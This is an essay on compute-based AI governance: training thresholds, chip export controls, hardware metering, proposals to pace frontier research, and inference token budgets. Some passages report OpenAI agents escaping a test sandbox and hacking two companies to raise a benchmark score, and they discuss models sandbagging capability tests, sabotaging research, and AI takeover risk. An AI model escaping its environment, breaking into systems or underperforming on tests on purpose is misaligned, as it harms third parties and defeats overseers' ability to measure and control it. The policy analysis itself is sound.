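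Extending a teacher model's duties to its student is the better rule because it doesn't depend on a disputed conversion factor. But it would have to apply only above a minimum amount of teacher output, since ordinary web text now contains plenty of writing by large models. Regulators would also have to know which teacher a developer used.

### Enlarging a model

In model expansion, a developer copies the weights of a small trained model into part of a larger model, then trains the larger model. It learns faster because part of it is already trained. A count of the new run alone leaves out the operations used to train the small model, so the guidelines require developers to add them.

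Pistillo and Villalobos also want the law to account for the compute saved by expanding a model, which they put at 20% to 76%. They propose a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU for expanded models, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. The 76% figure comes from an experiment on a small image model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT, an older language model.

This proposal goes beyond counting compute. The count is complete once a developer has added the compute used to produce the copied weights, and the saving is an efficiency gain like those from better data or training recipes. Legislators don't set a separate threshold for each of those gains. They can revise the general threshold to cover all of them, while special discounts would require a regulator to estimate the saving from every new technique.

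### What chip makers did about export limits

Chip makers also adapt to limits, as American export controls on China show. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export AI chips to China if they exceed set performance limits, and it has usually refused to grant one. The limits are formally thresholds for needing a licence, but because of these refusals they have worked almost like caps for most of that time. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train large models, redesigned its products each time the department changed which quantities it measured.

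The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The performance score is the chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because thousands of chips have to work together on a large training run.

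Companies could freely export a chip that fell below either limit. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with a slower interconnect. It later made the same change to the faster H100 and called the result the H800.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Above the 2022 limits |
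| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Below the 2022 limits, above those of 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Above the 2022 limits |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | Below the 2022 limits, above those of 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which matched Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge tests. The main stage of training took about 54 days. To cope with the slow interconnect, its engineers sent each token to at most four servers and had chips exchange data while calculating. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The chips still ran at about 35% of their maximum speed, which is normal. The limit on interconnect bandwidth created extra engineering work for DeepSeek but did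 not stop it from training a leading model.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. The rule also set thresholds for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't replace one large chip with several small ones. The full controls also applied to chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

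Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9, just below the lighter limits. The 2023 rule had more effect on training. An H20 has about 15% of the H800's speed, so at the same efficiency DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 of them to train its model in 54 days. But the H20 has a faster interconnect than the H800 and more memory bandwidth than even the H100. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. This rate largely determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights as it writes each token.

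Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then relaxed the controls much further in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, the bureau has considered licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so this time the bureau seems to have set the limit to fit an existing chip.

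The rule makes another China-only redesign pointless. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American users. A chip made only for China would therefore have a quota of zero. The rule also improves measurement by requiring an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment.

By late 2026 the Chinese government was also limiting sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. It did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong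 Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A new American rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

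DeepSeek might have found its efficient methods without the export controls, and there is no control group to test this. But the two rules can still be compared. Under the earlier rule, Nvidia could cut a chip's interconnect bandwidth and leave its speed intact, and engineers could work around the loss. Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia had to cut the speed itself, which a buyer can make up for only with more chips or more time.

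### Limits built into the hardware

Export controls apply when a company sells a chip. Limits inside the chip or the data centre could apply while the chip runs, as a speed limiter does in a vehicle, and could also be used to check the compute that developers report. The EU guidelines allow a 30% error in those reports, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

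Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates how ready each one is. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term", which needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D", which means that no working prototype exists, to "speculative". These are the ratings that matter most for counting and limiting compute:

| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari | What it would leave out |
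|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Currently deployable | Chips that developers own themselves |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable, for rough detection | The difference between AI training and other heavy computing |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | What the chips calculate |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | What the chips calculate |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Which model the operations went into |
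| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | What the chip does while its licence is valid |
| Interconnect limits built into the chip | Speculative | Training methods that need little communication |

Metering and licences could work together. In one design, each chip holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. A regulator refills the allowance by sending a digitally signed licence, which the chip checks against a key built into its circuits. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops working. The design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave enough room for protection against tampering. A milder version would throttle an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

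The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter compute, but the chip's makers designed them for finding faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules when the data-centre operator cooperates, but too weak against a determined opponent.

Registering clusters, the groups of connected chips that train large models, is simpler. President Biden's order required reports on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H800s. At 35% of full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in 33 days. A cluster half that size would reach the same total in 66 days without having to be reported, because the threshold is based on a cluster's maximum speed and not on how many operations it has performed. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips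 were about a fiftieth of the number that would have required a report.

A developer can also split a training run across several sites or cloud providers, so that none of them has a record of all the compute used. Under proposals to combine these records, providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code, and issue a warning when it reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. They would also check who ultimately owns each customer and share the totals with one another or with a regulator. A chip registry could account for machines that developers own.

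Metering would make it much harder than self-reporting does to hide a large training run, including the training of a teacher model that a company never releases. But a chip's total would include evaluations and failed experiments, which the EU leaves out, and all the work of serving customers, so a regulator would need to separate these from the training that counts. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

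Even a perfect meter would not count operations performed before it was installed or on chips it doesn't cover. If a developer starts from downloaded weights or trains on a rival's outputs, the earlier training took place on someone else's chips. A meter would also not show how efficiently a training run used its operations.

A control built into chips would only cover chips whose makers had installed it. That is feasible while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but China is investing heavily in its own. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up such investment. Many governments would also object to buying chips that another country could switch off. Ansari mentions a proposal to require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

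Ansari quotes an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. If chip makers began in December 2026, widespread coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 300 by mid-2032.

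## Limits on the computing power spent on AI research

Legal thresholds on training compute apply to one model at a time. An AI company also uses compute for experiments, failed runs and AI systems that write its research code, and this work determines how quickly each model improves on the last. A limit on research compute would therefore limit the rate of progress, making it the closest AI equivalent to a speed limit. Interest in such limits grew in July 2026, when employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow down.

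### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

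In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi gives an early count of the letter's signatures by company: 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its workforce), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%), and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2%). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, who later disagreed about limits on pretraining loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, while xAI's staff were conspicuously absent. By early August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

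A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma if they would all prefer a slower race but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

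Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that engineers would immediately close a bridge if some of them put its chance of collapse at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

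### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The letter did not specify what "pacing" would involve. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposed four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government would enforce by making each company use all its compute to run existing models for outside customers. The company would keep earning revenue but have no compute for training. Its staff could still find cheaper ways to run models, and it might stockpile training data for later.

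The authors see the pause as a stopgap. Companies could resume training once the government had set two minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. The rest is available for making models more capable:

100% − 70% − 25% = 5%

That 5% would have to cover training, experiments and the AI systems that do research. A company that had been using half its compute for these things would have to cut that amount tenfold. But if its total compute then doubled every year, 5% of the total would match the amount it had used before the limit after a little more than three years.

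The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own forecasting model. In the main scenario, the minimums begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. In August, the group's members expected that to happen between 2027 and 2030. They assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capability research is 10%. For progress without the minimums, they used the median forecasts of two team members. Nobody has run an AI company with compute divided this way, so the estimate is much weaker evidence than the before-and-after counts behind Nilsson's power model.

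In the forecasts, the minimums slow progress, but the authors acknowledge that a constant share adds most of the extra time while AI capabilities are relatively low. In a simplified example, the early stage of automated research would take 12 months at full speed and the later, faster stage would take 3. A limit that makes both stages three times slower adds 24 months to the early stage and only 6 to the later one. The authors want most of the extra time to come late in the process, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

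Under this proposal, the government would regularly measure AI capabilities and tighten or loosen the limits on the share of computing power spent on AI research. A company could respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors might detect this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and by having AI systems check the company's research for signs of such training.

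### Keeping the newest models out of research

The government could instead restrict which models may do research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, because each new model would have to wait before it could contribute to the next.

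Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its CEO, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

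At the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier on its capabilities index, these waits would put the models doing research behind the newest ones by the following amounts:

| Wait | Gap at 16.6 points a year | Gap if progress doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's practice) | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for the law) | 2.7 to 4.1 points | 5.5 to 8.2 points |
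| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 12.5 points | 24.9 points |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart. A two-week delay gives a company time to test a model before it helps build its successor, but barely weakens the models that do the research. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both steps came after a group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

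A fixed wait puts a company's researchers further behind the newest models when progress is faster, so it slows research most when a slowdown matters most. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might also accept the rule more easily, since they would expect it to slow progress very little. The public would get new models before the company's own researchers did, and the wait would delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research.

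A limit on computing power for AI research is difficult to apply because it is hard to decide what counts as research. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up some code may be working on a product or on the next training run, and the same code may serve both. Auditors would have to read records of how staff use the models. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would make the rule less burdensome but easier to evade.

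### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project most wants to limit the chance that AI systems permanently take power from people. Compute shares and waiting periods are proxies for that chance, while the project's preferred long-term option would limit it directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a maximum, for example 1% a month.

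The figure comes from an illustration in which AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the authors put this at roughly 1% per company per month. If each month's risk is independent, three companies at that level for 18 months give:

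1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

But the policy is meant to lengthen this period. If it lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month, so a regulator would have to limit the total risk for the whole period as well as set a monthly maximum.

The paper calls the 1% figure enormously high, but says companies might still struggle to meet it. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight-hours, and 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

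A ceiling on risk would reward precautions that a limit on compute share would not, such as using a safer but less efficient algorithm or withdrawing a model that tried to pass its own goals to its successor. But the risk of an AI takeover cannot be measured reliably, because there have been no takeovers on which to base an estimate. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, companies would press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. METR already examines risks at several companies, but its report includes no numerical risk estimates.

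### A cap and a tax on research compute

Calero, writing as felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would limit an amount of compute instead of a share. His design has three parts:

- a cap on the total compute that a company may spend on research and development in a year
- a tax on research compute below the cap, with a rate that rises with the amount and a starting point high enough to spare small companies
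- a cap on the compute for any single training run.

The caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly at some level of capability, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. Calero proposes a separate tax on deployment to address unemployment. The cap on single runs is a backstop that prevents a company from putting its whole annual allowance into one run. By one estimate, which covers only one company in one year, final training runs use about 10% of research compute. If the annual cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, a company that would normally spend 10²⁶ on its final run could otherwise make that run ten times as large. The single-run cap is also harder to evade, because a company can't easily pass off a huge training run as something else.

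A tax lets the most valuable research continue, while a cap stops all research above the limit. But as AI research becomes more profitable, companies will pay the tax and expand anyway, so a regulator would have to keep raising the rate. Calero rejects tradable permits like those for carbon emissions because a computing operation at a leading AI company is riskier than one at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage no matter who emits it. He would let companies earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

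A cap on research compute would be harder to enforce than a limit on single training runs, because companies spread research compute over many experiments. A company could also split itself into several firms, each with its own cap. Even if the leading company complied, the cap would hold it back while its followers caught up, and companies would still learn from one another's published research.

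### Why a short pause can backfire

Calero's main argument against a short pause is that it creates an overhang, a gap between what companies are allowed to build and what they could build. During a six-month ban on large training runs, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the ban ends, companies use all these improvements at once, and capabilities rise faster than they would have without a pause.

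The timing matters because of what Calero calls a critical window, the range of capability in which safety work is most useful but the worst dangers have not yet arrived. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year and the window is 10 points wide. Without a limit, developers spend 12 months in it. A six-month pause before the window delays it but does not lengthen it. If progress then runs at double speed until it catches up with the original trend, developers pass through the window in six months. A cap that halves the rate of progress throughout the window extends it to 24 months.

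Calero expects real progress to catch up only partly, so the loss would be smaller than in this example. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on pretraining in 2026, something similar has already happened by accident.

Nobody knows where the critical window begins, so Calero favours a gradually rising cap that a regulator can adjust. The longer a limit lasts, the larger the overhang becomes, which makes breaking the rules easier and more rewarding. Over several years the overhang might grow more slowly, because weaker demand for chips would slow hardware improvement. Calero accepts that a complete pause could still be right if danger appears abruptly and without warning signs.

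### A treaty that caps training

MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

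The treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU threshold. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 38 times the cap. Magic's smaller run, which matched a leading open-weight model with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, was below the cap, so inspectors would have had to stop it because of its new training methods. The treaty would let them do so because it allows monitored runs to use only approved methods.

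Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. At 35% of full speed, 16 such chips would take almost six years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, one chip could do the work of 27, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The treaty therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

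They acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that there is no political will for it yet.

### Checking what the compute is for

Minimum shares of compute for safety research only work if an auditor can tell safety research from capability research, and most projects probably mix the two. The AI Futures Project proposes avoiding this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety allocation. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

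Publication could also make the safety research worse. A company might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so the results would be less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would allow some secrecy, for example about a model's design, and start with a safety minimum of only 5%. The minimum would rise towards 25% if the projects produced more safety progress than capability progress. Alternatively, auditors could judge each project's purpose and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's main models.

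The customer share is easier to define, but companies could still exploit it. A company could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm generate training data with it, and then buy the data. Under the proposal, companies could not buy AI-generated data or train on records of how customers use their models.

Small reporting errors matter because capability research takes up such a small share of compute. If a company reported using 70% of its compute for customers but used only 65%, it could double its capability research from 5% to 10%. The customer figure would be off by about 7%, far less than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in reports of training compute. Calero suggests subtracting customer use from the total compute a company owns, but this gives the wrong answer if the company labels research as customer use.

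Both companies and governments would need auditors inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and the company has since begun working with them. An agreement between rival countries would probably also need checks built into hardware.

The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests a simpler limit, a minimum interval between a company's frontier releases. The interval would grow by perhaps two weeks each time until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone can see release dates, but a company could keep improving its models internally between releases and use them for research.

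### Foreign competitors

A limit in one country lasts only as long as that country can tolerate others catching up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models and using American methods and would slow down too. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months.

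Either estimate leaves some time for domestic limits, and the US government could lift them if China came close. The AI Futures Project also argues that racing ahead may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a foreign state from stealing their models. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead later.

Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He favours coordination among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to reach an agreement with China. Such an agreement could provide years of extra time, but it would leave large amounts of compute that were not being used for research. If the agreement collapsed, companies could suddenly use all of that compute to build more capable models.

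### Whether slower research would mean less harm

A research limit is worthwhile only if people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, and he believes an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found the case for preparation stronger than the case for slowing down now. Its August 2026 report concluded that companies are making rapid progress towards automating AI research, but that the resulting acceleration and risks are less well understood. At the time, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities. In November, METR found a speed-up when it analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss, a different measure that covered only one company.

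IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy. It would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making research safer. This resembles the minimum shares, but it would apply only after a company crossed a threshold. To work in time, it would need thresholds that companies can't pass between one test and the next. For now, IFP recommends measures that would be useful even if AI research never accelerates, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a programme to develop ways of verifying how companies use compute.

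Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much AI's effects on society depend on its capabilities. They expect AI to improve quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of those effects. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. They agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand harm.

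Their argument is persuasive for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as job losses, because employers can take years to reorganise work around a new model. It is weaker for the incident that preceded the July letter. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal test, so the harm did not depend on any customer or institution adopting the system. A limit on research could delay more capable versions of such agents, and stronger security at companies like Hugging Face could reduce the damage the agents do.

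## Limits on computing power at the time of use

A limit on research does not change existing models, but people can get more out of them by using more computing power on each problem. Researchers call this inference scaling. Developers can use it to make up for a limit on training compute. Providers can also limit this computing power, which they already measure because they charge customers by the token.

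### Three ways to spend more on a problem

A model can reason for longer before it answers, which lets it check its work and change course. A user can run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best or most common answer. Several agents can also work at once, with one dividing up the problem and combining the results. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning sequential scaling and repeated attempts parallel scaling. Many systems mix the two, for example by exploring several partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones.

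Smaller models can sometimes beat much larger ones when both use the same inference compute, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). These amounts of compute are tiny compared with training. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a run of 50 million tokens takes at most 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting comparisons between tokens in its context. That is about a millionth of the compute Meta used to train it.

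### Effort settings and token budgets

Developers can control how much computing power a model uses in several ways. A reasoning-effort setting adjusts how much the model reasons. A token budget limits the reasoning in one call or the total for a whole task, and an output limit cuts off a single reply at a set length. Agent software can also stop once it reaches a limit on turns, time or money spent.

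*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used both main kinds of setting, effort levels and token budgets. OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high effort, with no way to turn reasoning off. For Claude and open-weight models, the researchers could turn reasoning off or ask for a maximum number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. Larger requested budgets were only modestly linked to longer reasoning. A requested budget is not a cap, because the model may use many more or fewer tokens than requested.

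Even a strict limit on each call does little to limit the total computing power used on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call but up to 30 million tokens in total for some tasks. A total of 10 million is enough for 625 calls of 16,000 tokens each.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p and, if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

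1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and 300 attempts 95% of the time.

This shows why a cap on each call doesn't limit the total. If a provider halves the token budget per attempt and p falls from 2% to 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts instead of 35 for an even chance of success. Each attempt costs half as much, so the total cost hardly changes. The cap works better on tasks that no short attempt can finish, but a user may be able to save a summary of an unfinished attempt and give it to the model in a new call. McFadyen and colleagues did this within a single run. Whenever the text in use passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary written by the model.

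Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. A model with a 1% chance on every task in a set will solve most of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but extra attempts don't help it. Models also repeat themselves. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly without telling them whether any was right, more than 90% of runs on four of five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

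Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the software told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it didn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any of the answers was right. Using an imperfect score to choose the best of many outputs causes other problems. Hackers rarely have this difficulty, because they can test whether a password works.

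The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American standards agency, NIST, gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. At the bottom of that range, a 90% chance of at least one success would take about 900 attempts.

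Cost is not a major obstacle to repeated attempts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. But the simulated network has no active defenders. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders and make the next attempt harder.

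### How much success depends on the budget

In early 2026, AISI and the company Irregular measured how computing power at the time of use affects AI agents' success on hacking tasks. AISI raised its token budget to 50 million per attempt, and agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Attempts with the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

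A token budget is easy to measure, but a provider has to cut it drastically to have much effect. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points, so halving the larger budget would only cut success from 30% to about 25%. By comparison, halving the mean speed on a road prevents 94% of fatal accidents in Nilsson's power model.

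Token budgets matter most for long tasks. In AISI's hacking tests and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

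Researchers summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 80% reliability, the best models' horizon on AISI's hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. A strict token budget would therefore have limited these models to much shorter tasks.

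The effect doesn't last, however. AISI had estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow from 2 hours to 14 in 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months, and new models could then do with the small budget what older models could do only with the large one. New models reached that point sooner. AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested in spring 2026, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. A provider would have to keep lowering its token cap to hold capability constant.

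Outside hacking, the results vary more. McFadyen and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They compared the usual budget with a larger one. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same number of tokens in total.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Success: one long run | Success: any of ten short runs |
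|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 42% | 61% |
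| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50% | 78% |

Results on the two software benchmarks improved little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. The success rate on HealthBench, which counts any score above the median as a success, hardly rose with 600 times as many tokens, perhaps because the models had no way to check their answers. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The newest models gained least from splitting their tokens among ten runs, and on FrontierMath three of the six did worse that way. A limit on parallel attempts would therefore restrict older models more than newer ones.

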